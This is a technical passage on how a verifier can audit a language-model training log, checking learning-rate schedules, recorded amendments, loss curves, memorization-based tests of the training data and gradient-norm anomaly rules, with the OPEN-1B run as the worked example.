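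The same method works partway through the run. Donaghy and colleagues' loss table gives the step at which training reached each of nine token counts. For 10 billion tokens, the verifier subtracts the 4,001,366,016 tokens of the first phase and divides the rest by 4,718,592, the number of tokens in each second-phase step. The result is 1,271.3, which rounds up to 1,272 steps. Adding the 1,272 steps of the first phase gives 2,544, the step in the table. For 200 billion tokens, the division gives 41,537.5, and 1,272 + 41,538 = 42,810, which also matches the table, as do the results for the other seven token counts.

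The step count should also be consistent with the training time. At Gensyn's median speeds of 28.0 seconds per step in the second phase and 47.1 in the third, those two phases take about 26.8 days. The reported training time was 27.8 days, which leaves about a day for the first 1,272 steps and any slower steps.

### OPEN-1B's learning rate

OPEN-1B's rate rose for 667 steps to a peak of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, then followed a cosine down to a tenth of that, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, at 400 billion tokens. The warmup used the smallest batch size, so w = 667 × 3,145,728, or about 2.098 billion tokens. (Donaghy and colleagues also call the whole small-batch phase a warmup, but that lasted 1,272 steps.)

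At 200 billion tokens, the run is 197.902/397.902 = 0.4974 of the way through the decay. The cosine of 0.4974π is 0.0083, and the rate is:

0.45 × 10⁻⁴ + ½ · 4.05 × 10⁻⁴ · 1.0083 = 2.492 × 10⁻⁴

This assumes that the cosine starts when the warmup ends. Some programs measure it from the first token of the run instead, which at 200 billion tokens gives exactly 2.475 × 10⁻⁴. Donaghy and colleagues describe the schedule in words that fit either version:

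| Tokens consumed | Step | Rate if the cosine starts after the warmup (× 10⁻⁴) | Rate if it starts at token 0 (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2,544 | 4.496 | 4.494 |
| 100 billion | 21,617 | 3.925 | 3.907 |
| 200 billion | 42,810 | 2.492 | 2.475 |
| 300 billion | 64,003 | 1.049 | 1.043 |
| 400 billion | 80,957 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The two versions differ by less than 1%, but rounding errors are far smaller than that, so the verifier could tell from one record in the middle of the run which version the program used. If the manifest included the formula, the verifier wouldn't need to infer it from the log. A verifier who used step numbers instead of tokens would expect 2.317 × 10⁻⁴ at step 42,810 and wrongly accuse the prover of training at a rate 7% or 8% too high.

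Prover and verifier may still disagree in the last digits, because programs calculate cosines slightly differently and some work in 32 bits and others in 64. A tolerance of one part in a million allows for these differences and still detects a one-step shift in the middle of the run, where the rate falls by about 30 parts in a million per step. If the log stored rates in the 16-bit format BF16, the entry would stay the same for about 250 steps at a time.

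The curve is almost flat near the peak, so for roughly the first 1,800 steps after the warmup, a one-step shift changes the rate by less than the tolerance. The verifier should therefore check token counts exactly and use the tolerance only for rates.

A shift of one step throughout the log is probably harmless. The program may have calculated the learning rate from the token count after the step rather than before it, which at step 42,810 changes the result from 2.49181 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.49174 × 10⁻⁴. If the shift begins partway through the log, the prover needs to explain it.

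### Deviations the verifier can detect

If a developer raises the learning rate by 5% for a few hundred steps without declaring the change, and the log contains the true values, each of those values will differ from the declared schedule by many thousands of times the tolerance.

Deleting records leaves a gap in the token count, about 472 million tokens for 100 records in OPEN-1B's second phase. The prover could close the gap by renumbering the later records and lowering their token counts, but the run would then end short of its 400-billion-token budget unless the prover invented 100 records to replace the missing ones. Extra records would push the total over the budget. The check covers only steps that appear in the log, so Berghoff's attacker, who leaves the extra steps out of the record, would pass.

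Schedule mistakes are common after a restart. If the program reloads the weights but not the schedule's counter, the learning rate drops to almost zero and a second warmup appears in the log. If the counter resumes 100 steps behind midway through the run, the rates are about 0.3% too high, which is 3,000 times the tolerance.

The learning rate can also match the declared schedule when a run starts from the wrong weights. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes a run that should have continued from an earlier checkpoint but started from random weights because the file path was wrong. The resulting model solved none of 50 validation tasks. A model trained with the correct path and the same data and learning rate solved 12. The two runs would log the same learning rates, but the hashes of their starting states would differ.

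The learning rates can also look correct when the batch size changes at the wrong time, because a token-based schedule sets the rate by token count, whatever the batch size. Suppose OPEN-1B had doubled its batch at 350 billion tokens instead of 360 billion. Every rate would still fit its token count, but the token count would start rising by 9,437,184 per step too early, and the run would take 79,898 steps instead of 80,957.

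### Changing the schedule during a run

OPT-175B's learning rate was supposed to rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and then fall in a straight line to a tenth of that. When the loss diverged, meaning that it rose and didn't recover, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued at a lower rate. Zhang and colleagues published the original plan and a graph of the rates they used. Meta also released the team's logbook, which runs to 114 pages according to *OPT-175B*, a page on an independent website. Engineers can explain their reasons in a logbook like this, but a program can't calculate the expected rate for each step from prose.

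An amendment in the log can serve both purposes. Suppose a run with OPT-175B's schedule and batches of about 2 million tokens diverges shortly before step 50,000. The developer returns to step 49,000 and halves the rate. The amendment could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Amendment 1, 14 March, 09:20 UTC |
| Last record before the amendment | Step 50,000, with its chain value |
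| Training resumes from | Checkpoint at step 49,000, with its state hash |
| First step under the new rule | 49,001 |
| New rule | Half the declared rate at every later step, ending at 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reason | Loss diverged from step 49,700 |

The verifier now expects a learning rate of about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at step 49,001 instead of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. The new rule has to specify the rate for all the remaining steps, because "lower the rate to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵" could mean holding it there, decaying to the original final rate or decaying to half that final rate. Step 49,001 appears twice in the log, so the verifier applies each rule by the order of records in the chain, not by step number, and the old rule still applies to the abandoned steps.

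Some software already produces most of this information. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a system in which a user changes a running job by sending it structured commands, for example to set the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ or to load a checkpoint and branch from it. The logging program could copy each command into the chain and add the step, the state hash and the reason.

Marin's runs show why developers should record changes as they happen. Marin's account of its 8B model, written after training, describes the same increase in batch size as 50% in one place and threefold in another. Threefold fits the other numbers in the account, because the batch went from about 4 million to 12 million tokens and Marin raised the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻³ to 1.7 × 10⁻³, a factor of roughly the square root of three. Without those numbers, a reader couldn't work out which figure was right.

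Marin recorded batch changes by step for its 32B model. It cut the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences at step 18,500, so that the batch would divide evenly among three groups of chips instead of four, and restored it at step 21,010. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, the first 80,000 steps should have consumed 2.679 trillion tokens, which matches the total Marin reports. Without the temporary cut, the total would have been 2.684 trillion. Marin also accidentally disabled a limit on the size of updates for several thousand steps. Developers can't file an amendment for a change they haven't noticed, and this one didn't affect the learning rate, but a hash of the active settings in each record would have revealed it.

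Amendments can become so frequent that the original schedule means little. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rewrites the optimizer's code during training. The agent made about 100 decisions in one image-generation run and set separate learning rates for different parts of the model. In another run, it halved the rate for one small component after step 7,506 because that component's successive gradients kept pointing in partly opposite directions, a sign that the updates were overshooting. At about step 190,000, it moved the start of the final decay from step 320,000 to step 280,000. The agent gave a reason for each change, so its notes already resemble amendments. The log also needs the step at which each change takes effect, because training can continue while the agent thinks. In one set of runs, this typically delayed its edits by 65 updates.

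If the prover amends the schedule during a run, the verifier can check the logged rates against the amendments. But a prover who may change the rate at any time can make almost any sequence of rates comply. The manifest could limit this by declaring a maximum rate, a maximum number of amendments, or the conditions that justify an amendment. The prover should publish each amendment before running the steps it covers, as with the original manifest.

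### Reported and applied rates

All these checks use the learning rate that the prover recorded. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), which collected detailed measurements of training, calculated the gradient norm from the gradient itself. It took the learning rate from the scheduler, the part of the program that computes the planned rate. This is a normal way to log the learning rate, but it means the log and the schedule can agree simply because both come from the same formula.

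Suppose the code that updates the weights doubles every change after the scheduler has reported the learning rate. At step 42,810 of OPEN-1B's schedule, the log would contain 2.492 × 10⁻⁴, but the weights would change as if the rate were 4.984 × 10⁻⁴. Every record would still match the declared schedule and pass the check. The doubling could be sabotage or a forgotten multiplier in the code.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly notes that records of data and settings cannot by themselves rule out a modified learning-rate schedule. Its system checks the schedule inside the cryptographic proof for each step. With an ordinary log, the verifier needs the training states before and after a step to work out which rate the program applied. Someone inventing a run can copy every rate from the schedule, so a perfect match is very weak evidence that any training took place. A mismatch is much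 more informative, since an honest prover with a complete schedule and up-to-date amendments should have none.

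## Checking the reported loss

A verifier can calculate the loss from the schedule only at the first step, before the model has learned anything. After that, the verifier can check that the loss continues smoothly through restarts and that the whole curve has roughly the shape the schedule should produce. The first-step check is the strongest of the three, and the check on the curve's shape is the weakest.

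### The starting loss

An untrained language model has no information about which token comes next, so it should give each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. Its average loss is then about −ln(1/V) = ln V. OPEN-1B's tokenizer has 128,256 tokens, so its loss should start near 11.76 nats.

The real starting loss is usually a little higher than ln V, because random weights make the model favour some tokens arbitrarily. If the raw token scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the expected loss is ln V + σ²/2. In OPEN-1B, each score is the sum of 2,048 products of a random weight and a number of typical size 1. Donaghy and colleagues drew those weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations, which leaves a variance of about 0.00031. The scores therefore have a variance of 2,048 × 0.00031 ≈ 0.63,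 and the loss should start near 11.76 + 0.32 = 12.08. If the logged loss includes OPEN-1B's small extra term, it should be about 0.015 higher.

Other design choices shift the starting loss further:

| Choice | Starting loss |
|---|---|
| All output weights start at zero | Exactly ln V |
| Larger random output weights | Higher, by half the variance of the scores |
| One shared matrix for input and output tokens | Can be several nats higher, because the model at first expects each token to repeat |
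| Output biases set to match how common each token is | Several nats lower |
| First log entry averages many steps | Lower, because the loss falls quickly at first |
| Training continues from a declared model | That model's loss on the new data |

The first held-out loss that Donaghy and colleagues report for OPEN-1B is 6.59, so they must have measured it after some training. A verifier who took it for the starting loss would wrongly suspect inherited weights.

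If the manifest describes the starting weights as OPEN-1B's does, the only innocent explanation for a first entry of 3 nats is a logging mistake. Otherwise, the model had already learned a lot of language before the run began. A prover can hide this earlier training by keeping the inner layers of a trained model and replacing only the output layer with random weights. The loss would then start near 12 and fall much faster than it does in a new model. A prover can also simply write 12.08 in the log. If the prover has published the random seed, the verifier should regenerate the starting weights and compare hashes, which is a far better test.

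### Continuity across restarts

When a restart repeats some steps, comparing the two losses for each repeated step is a precise check, because both are computed from the same weights and batch.

If the program resumes exactly where it stopped, no steps repeat, and the verifier has to compare the average loss before and after the restart. Suppose the loss typically varies by 0.05 nats from one batch to the next. Chance would then make the 100-step averages on either side differ by about 0.007, so a jump of 0.03 would need an explanation. The loss can rise because the program lost the optimizer's running averages or loaded an old checkpoint. It can fall because the program went back to the start of the data and is repeating text the model has already seen.

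Loading an old checkpoint becomes harder to notice as a run progresses. OPEN-1B's held-out loss fell from 3.09 to 2.78 between 10 and 50 billion tokens, but only from 2.60 to 2.59 between 300 and 350 billion. Restarting from the wrong checkpoint late in the run could therefore discard 50 billion tokens of training and raise the loss by only 0.01. For the same reason, a swap between two equally good models may leave no visible jump in the loss.

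Rollbacks can also make the published curve smoother than the training was. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, counts a spike when the loss exceeds the median over the preceding 1% of the run by more than five times the local variability. For the 32-billion-weight model, the count includes spikes on branches that the developers later abandoned. A verifier can count those spikes only if the log keeps the abandoned steps.

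### Predicting the curve from the schedule

Researchers have found formulas that predict the whole loss curve from the learning rates. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed

L(s) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

L(s) is the held-out loss at step s, and S₁ is the sum of the learning rates up to that step, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂, the annealing (decay) area, measures how much the learning rate has fallen. The other letters are constants fitted to real runs.

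A cut in the learning rate doesn't take full effect at once, so S₂ adds it gradually:

S₂ = Σᵢ mᵢ, with mᵢ = λ · mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

With λ = 0.999, the value used in the paper, a cut of size Δ eventually adds about 1,000 · Δ to S₂, with about 63% of that added within 1,000 steps.

Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million weights, one with a constant learning rate and one with cosine decay. The result was L = 2.628 + 0.429 · S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 · S₂. It predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under other schedules with a mean error of about 0.2%, or roughly 0.006 nats.

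These constants show how large a drop a decay phase should leave. Suppose the rate stays at 2 × 10⁻⁴ until step 16,000 and then either remains there or falls in a straight line to zero at step 20,000:

| Schedule | Loss at step 16,000 | Loss at step 20,000 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.854 | 2.828 | 0.026 |
| Linear decay | 2.854 | 2.778 | 0.076 |

The loss falls about three times as much with the decay, although the weights move only half as far. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a common explanation in which the loss is like a valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights move downstream but keep bouncing between the valley's sides. Smaller steps let them settle towards the river, so the loss falls quickly as soon as the decay begins. If a log records a decay phase like this one but its held-out loss doesn't fall faster,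 the program probably didn't apply the logged learning rates.

The drop should lag behind the change in learning rate. When Tissue and colleagues reversed the direction of the learning rate, the loss continued on its previous trend for a while before it turned. A cosine schedule spreads the decay over nearly the whole run, so there is no separate drop to look for. A constant rate should also produce no drop. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) uses a constant rate for all its experiments, while acknowledging that a final decay would lower the loss. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) describes a training method that has no decay schedule and whose loss falls roughly as one over the square root of the step number. A curve fitted to the loss between 5% and 15% of the way through one run predicted the rest almost exactly.

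Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, replaced the annealing area with a more detailed correction:

L(t) = L₀ + A · (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − B · Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · G(ηₖ^(−γ) · Sₖ(t))

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup, and Sₖ(t) is the sum from step k to step t. Each cut in the learning rate lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the cut, and G rises from 0 towards 1 as that effect builds up. Luo and colleagues found that the loss keeps improving after a sudden cut for longer than in the earlier law, where the effect levels off exponentially, and they chose G to match.

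They fitted both laws to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, then predicted runs with other schedules and up to 72,000 steps. The mean errors, in nats, were:

| Weights in the model | Annealing law | Multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The multi-power law's worst errors were 0.4% to 0.7% of the loss, at most about 0.02 nats for the largest model. Three runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.001, so no formula could predict the loss much more accurately than that. The predictions were less accurate for long runs and high peak learning rates.

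Later work builds on both laws. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds the annealing area to a formula for models trained on text and images, and *Puro-2B* (2026) applies the multi-power law to an "effective" learning rate, which depends on both the size of the weights and the scheduled rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs with rising, falling and oscillating learning rates had nearly the same loss curve when changes in the size of the weights kept the effective rate the same. A matching loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the program used the declared rates.

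The compute required is a bigger practical problem. The constants depend on the model and the batch size, so a verifier can't take them from a paper. Fitting them independently would mean training the same model several times, each for perhaps a third of the full run. The verifier could instead fit the law to the first part of the prover's log and predict the rest. This takes almost no compute, but it only tests whether the log is internally consistent.

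### Comparing the curve with a smaller run

A small model can provide an independent reference. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that loss curves from models of different sizes fall almost exactly on one another after rescaling:

ℓ(x) = (L(x · T) − L̂) / (L(T) − L̂)

Here x is the fraction of training completed, T is the total number of steps, and L̂ is an estimate of the loss that no amount of training could remove. The paper calls this collapse.

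Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. Simply dividing each curve by its final loss (L̂ = 0) worked best. The curves matched only when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per weight, and the same value of

τ = B / (η · λ · D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, η is the peak learning rate, D is the total number of tokens, and λ is now the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. τ measures how long an update keeps influencing the weights, as a fraction of the run.

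For OPEN-1B, the declared settings give about 248 tokens per weight and a τ of 0.26 for most of the run. A verifier could train a model with 100 million weights on 25 billion tokens, with the same schedule and τ, using about 0.4% of the original computation. The match might be imperfect because Bergsma and colleagues also scaled the starting weights and learning rates to the model's width, and OPEN-1B did not scale its starting weights that way. The verifier would also have to copy OPEN-1B's changes in batch size.

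The method has located a fault in a real run. In the first attempt to train a model with 1.8 billion weights, the smoothed training loss rose suddenly after 90% of the run. Bergsma and colleagues compared the curve with that of a model with 500 million weights and saw that the two had begun to separate at about 60%, when the run restarted on a new allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which appeared only when the program split batches into pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier point, the curve followed the smaller model's closely. A verifier looking only for a jump at the restart could easily have missed the error.

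In that case the fault also affected the final loss, so dividing by it would have distorted the whole curve. Bergsma and colleagues instead choose the divisor that best aligns the two curves between 25% and 50% of training. A verifier should do the same even with a finished log.

Other faults leave the loss unaffected for a long time. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately introduced an error into low-precision attention code. The pattern of weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested alarms on 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. A simple rule for loss spikes caught 17% of the failures, and the best detector, which combined many statistics, caught 41%.

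All of these were honest runs. Someone inventing a log can use the same formulas to produce a convincing curve, including the drop in loss as the learning rate decays, and add random noise. Bergsma and colleagues could pick the best training settings after 10% to 30% of a run by extrapolating the loss, so a prover could also train for that long and make up the rest of the log. A normal curve is therefore weak evidence that the training took place, though an odd one is still a good reason to ask for checkpoints.

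### Choosing a tolerance

The prediction errors above are for loss on held-out text. Most logs contain the loss on each training batch, which is much noisier because every batch has different text. OPEN-1B has both. Donaghy and colleagues fitted the training loss with 3.53 · T^(−0.057) and the held-out loss with 3.44 · T^(−0.050), where T is billions of tokens. The first formula accounts for 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71) and the second for 93%. The table gives the measured losses and their distance from these formulas:

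| Tokens (billions) | Training loss, 2,000-step average | Distance from fit | Held-out loss | Distance from fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.76 | −0.06 | 2.78 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 2.64 | −0.08 | 2.70 | −0.03 |
| 150 | 2.56 | −0.09 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| 200 | 2.61 | 0.00 | 2.63 | −0.01 |
| 250 | 2.66 | +0.08 | 2.61 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 2.56 | +0.01 | 2.60 | +0.01 |
| 350 | 2.59 | +0.06 | 2.59 | +0.02 |
| 400 | 2.60 | +0.09 | 2.58 | +0.03 |

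Between 150 and 250 billion tokens, the average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66, while the held-out loss fell throughout. A verifier with only the training-loss column might conclude that the model was getting worse.

Donaghy and colleagues attribute such rises to the mix of data in the batches. The program chose among four sources at random with fixed probabilities, and 2,000 steps contain more than nine billion tokens, so the proportions can hardly have changed much by chance. But the text within each source probably varied, because the program read each source one large file at a time. A verifier with the data can check this by measuring the loss of the 100-billion-token checkpoint on text from around 150 and 250 billion tokens. If the loss is about 0.1 nats higher on the later text, the explanation holds.

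The distances for the held-out loss instead rise steadily from −0.05 to +0.03, which suggests that the formula has slightly the wrong shape. It ignores the learning rate and assumes that the loss can fall to zero.

For training loss averaged over thousands of steps, a tolerance of about 0.1 nats is defensible, since a tighter one would have flagged OPEN-1B, an honest run. For loss on a fixed held-out set, the verifier can use about 0.05 nats with a simple power law, or about 0.02 with a schedule-aware law fitted to runs of the same model. The difference matters for the decay check because, in the worked example, decay lowered the final loss by 0.05 nats compared with a constant rate. That reduction can be seen in a held-out curve, but in a training curve like OPEN-1B's, changes in the data would obscure it.

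Bergsma and colleagues also needed held-out text to interpret their curves. When they trained on 234 tokens per weight, their larger models departed from the shared curve late in training because the training loss fell more than expected. The held-out loss stayed in line with the projections.

The prover should therefore commit to a held-out set before training, keep it out of the training data, and log the loss on it at every checkpoint. The verifier can later recompute any of these values from an opened checkpoint. When no text repeats, the verifier can also compare the training loss with the held-out loss. OPEN-1B's training run used no document twice, and the program measured each batch's loss before updating the model on it, so the two losses should be similar if the held-out set has the same mix of text; they ended at 2.60 and 2.58. A training loss that stays well below the held-out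 loss may mean that the model had already been trained on those batches.

### Testing which data the model learned from

A log can contain a plausible loss curve and still list the wrong training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested for this with the checkpoints. Their method relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. They define the memorization of a piece of text d by a model with weights W as

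M(d, W) = average held-out loss − loss on d

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's memorization of each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that data, and then faded. The verifier can look for this pattern by measuring the loss on 1% of the data at a few checkpoints. This check and the test of data order described below use about 1.3% as much compute as training.

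The same measurement can show that a prover skipped data. The verifier measures how much memorization of each text increased between two checkpoints, and finds the level below which the lowest 10% of held-out texts fall. Very few texts that the model trained on should fall below it. If the prover skipped half of the texts it claims to have used, that half should behave like held-out text, so about 5% of all the claimed texts will fall below the level. Dividing 5% by 10% gives an upper estimate of the share skipped, which here is one half. In the GPT-2 experiments, this test distinguished complete training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of a stretch. It didn't give a useful limit for the smallest model tested, which had 70 million weights.

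Choi and colleagues also simulated a prover who hides part of a run by jumping to a later model and inventing checkpoints in between. They made the false checkpoints by averaging the weights of the two real ones, and chose the averages so that the held-out loss curve looked normal. The memorization test detected the false checkpoints because they had not memorized the data they were supposedly just trained on.

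Choi and colleagues tie the order of the data to its content to stop a prover from looking for a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The prover hashes every item, joins the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the random seed. That seed determines the starting weights, the order of the data and which items to hold out. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and reshuffles all the data. OPEN-1B's order comes from the fixed seed 42 and the names of the sources and files, so editing a document would leave the order of the others unchanged.

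The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints fit the committed order. For each checkpoint, it samples texts that the order places just before it and counts how many had a larger increase in memorization than the median for all the training data. If the order were false, each text would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so only about 0.2% of the time. The verifier can combine the evidence from all checkpoints.

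The main weakness is undisclosed data, since the verifier can't measure the loss on text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the memorization test didn't detect it. The additions caused a spike in the distance between checkpoints, and re-running the stretch confirmed them, but both checks could miss a few added documents, which are enough for some backdoors. The tests can also miss small direct changes to the weights. Memorization becomes weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, although it was still clear in a model with one billion weights. Committing to the data order also requires all the data, or at least large blocks of it, to exist before training on it begins. This rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training.

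## Checking gradient norms and flagging abnormal updates

The verifier has no formula for what the gradient norm should be at a given step. It can check whether the program responded to a large norm as the declared rules require, and whether the norm fell further than those rules allow when the batch grew. Beyond that, it can only look for steps whose norm is unusual for that part of the run. Honest runs contain hundreds of these steps, so the verifier spends much of its effort ruling out harmless causes.

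### The clipping rule

If g is the gradient and c the clipping limit, the program replaces g with

g̃ = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Clipping keeps the gradient's direction and sets its norm to the smaller of ‖g‖ and the limit c. If the log has the norms from before and after clipping, the verifier can test this relation in every record. If it has only the norm after clipping, the verifier can check little more than that no entry exceeds c.

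If the gradient norm is infinite, the clipping formula multiplies the gradient by c/∞ = 0. The program then discards the whole batch but still moves the weights, using only the optimizer's averages from earlier steps. A log that shows an infinite norm before clipping and zero after it is therefore consistent with the rule, but the verifier should still investigate the cause. Hardware errors are one possibility. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately caused such errors during training, and some of them made the norm infinite.

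### What happens when the batch size changes

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the average gradient over all the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) writes G for that average and Σ for the covariance of the gradients from single examples. If the program draws B examples independently, the expected squared norm is

E‖g‖² = ‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B

The first term is the part of the gradient that the examples have in common. The second term is noise. tr(Σ) is the sum of the variance over all the weights, and averaging over B examples divides it by B. Doubling the batch size halves the second term and doesn't change the first, so the squared norm can fall by at most half, and the norm by at most 29%.

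OPEN-1B's batch doubled after step 76,718. Suppose the typical norm was 0.128 just before that, which is the median for most of the run. It should then settle somewhere between 0.091 and 0.128. Writing E₁ and E₂ for the average squared norms before and after, the verifier can also separate the two terms:

‖G‖² = 2E₂ − E₁

noise before doubling = 2(E₁ − E₂)

If the norm fell to 0.10, the first term would be 0.0036 and the noise 0.0128, so noise would have made up 78% of the original squared norm. If it fell to 0.08, the first term would be negative, which is impossible, so either the batch grew by more than the prover declared or something else changed at the same time. A norm that doesn't fall at all could mean that there was little noise to begin with, or that the program filled the larger batch by using every sequence twice.

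The check works best on a few hundred steps on either side of the change, because the norm also drifts for other reasons. It is only approximate for OPEN-1B. Sequences read from the same few large files probably resembled each other, so doubling the batch would remove somewhat less than half of the noise.

With an opened checkpoint, the verifier doesn't have to wait for a batch change. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured gradient norms for batches of 1 and 64 examples, averaged the results over 4,096 batches, and solved for the same two terms. This took one GPU per checkpoint, for models with one billion and seven billion weights. A verifier can use the two terms to predict the norm at the batch size the prover declared. A smaller model might work as a stand-in, because *OpenGNS* (2026) found that the ratio of tr(Σ) to ‖G‖², called the gradient noise scale, was roughly the same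 for models of different sizes at the same loss, provided the developers scaled the training settings to the model's width in a particular way. The check uses only the formula for the norm, so it doesn't matter that the noise scale can underestimate the best batch size by orders of magnitude, as *Supercharging Olmo-core* notes.

### A rule for flagging unusual norms

A fixed threshold works badly because the normal gradient norm changes during training. The gradient norm of *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, drifted upwards until about halfway through training and then declined, whereas in most runs it rises towards the end. The verifier should therefore compare each norm with recent ones.

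The verifier can take the rule that *K2-Horizon* uses to count loss spikes, which comes from *K2-V2*, and apply it to the logarithm of the gradient norm, xₜ:

zₜ = (xₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)

Here mₜ is the median of x over the preceding 1% of the run, about 810 steps for OPEN-1B. MADₜ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of those values from their running median. If the values are normally distributed, the factor 1.4826 makes z a number of standard deviations. The rule flags a step when z is above 5. For gradient norms, the verifier should also flag steps where z is below −5, since a sudden collapse is as abnormal as a spike.

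Medians are useful here because a spike hardly affects them. The norms 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14 and 7 have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 3, so a later norm of 2 would look ordinary by those measures. It would stand out against their median, which is still 0.13.

*K2-Horizon* counts neighbouring flags as a single episode, which ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. A verifier should also restart the window when the declared batch size changes, because the old median would be too high and could hide a spike. A running median follows any slow change, so the verifier should also compare the current median with the one from, say, 10,000 steps earlier.

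### How many false alarms to expect

OPEN-1B, an honest run, had a median norm of 0.129. The 99th percentile was 0.612, so a threshold there would flag about 810 steps. Higher thresholds flag fewer:

| Norm before clipping | First 1,300 steps | Remaining 79,657 steps | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | About 216 | About 127 | 343 |
| Above 2 | 56 | 33 | 89 |

A gradient-norm threshold of 1 would flag one step in six at the start of the run and about one in 630 after that. Large gradients are normal during warmup, so the verifier could reasonably set a separate rule for that period.

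The running-median rule would still produce false alarms. After step 1,300, the median gradient norm was 0.128 and the 95th percentile was 0.226. If the logarithms of the norms were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 0.35, and z would reach 5 at a norm of about 0.72. Less than one step in the whole run would then be expected to exceed 0.72, but OPEN-1B had at least 127, since that many had norms above 1. A verifier who treats z = 5 as a one-in-millions event will therefore accuse honest provers.

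If someone tampered with one update in a run like this and its norm came out above 1, it would be one of 344 flagged steps. A verifier who examined them in random order would check about 172 on average before finding it.

The number of alarms also can't be carried over from one run to another. *K2-Horizon* applied the z > 5 rule for loss to all its models, including the steps it later abandoned:

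| Total weights | Steps | Episodes in the final history | Episodes on abandoned branches | All episodes per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 11 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 21 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 46 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 127 |
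| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 45 |

One team trained all of these models with the same optimizer, yet the rates differ by a factor of about 40. The clipping limit was 1 in each case, but clipping took effect on 1.5% of the largest model's steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, compared with 0.42% of steps for OPEN-1B.

Large gradient norms gave little warning of these loss spikes. In the largest model, the odds that a spike would begin nearly doubled when the log gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher than usual. Earlier norms made no measurable difference. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the rise in those last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

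### OPEN-1B's rule for skipping updates

Automatic responses to large norms are easier to check than the norms themselves, because the verifier can run the same rule on the log. OPEN-1B's program skipped five updates whenever the norm before clipping exceeded 5. Donaghy and colleagues report two such events, with norms of 5.78 at step 1,782 and 6.88 at step 43,737, which matches their total of ten skipped updates.

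However, the table of gradient statistics lists the run's largest norm as 7.06, at step 247, which is well above 5. If the rule had applied there, the run would have had three events and at least fifteen skipped updates, unless the program counted differently.

Donaghy and colleagues don't explain this, so a verifier should ask Gensyn. The rule may have been off during warmup, Gensyn may have introduced it at one of the restarts, or the program may have compared the limit with something other than the logged norm. The verifier could also look for a condition on the step number in the published training code, or rerun training from the checkpoint at step 200 to see whether the program applied update 247. Applying it would probably have done little harm, because clipping cut the gradient to a seventh of its size and the learning rate was only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

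The description also leaves unclear whether the five skipped updates include the one that triggered the rule. If they don't, the abnormal gradient changes the weights before skipping begins. A manifest should specify both details.

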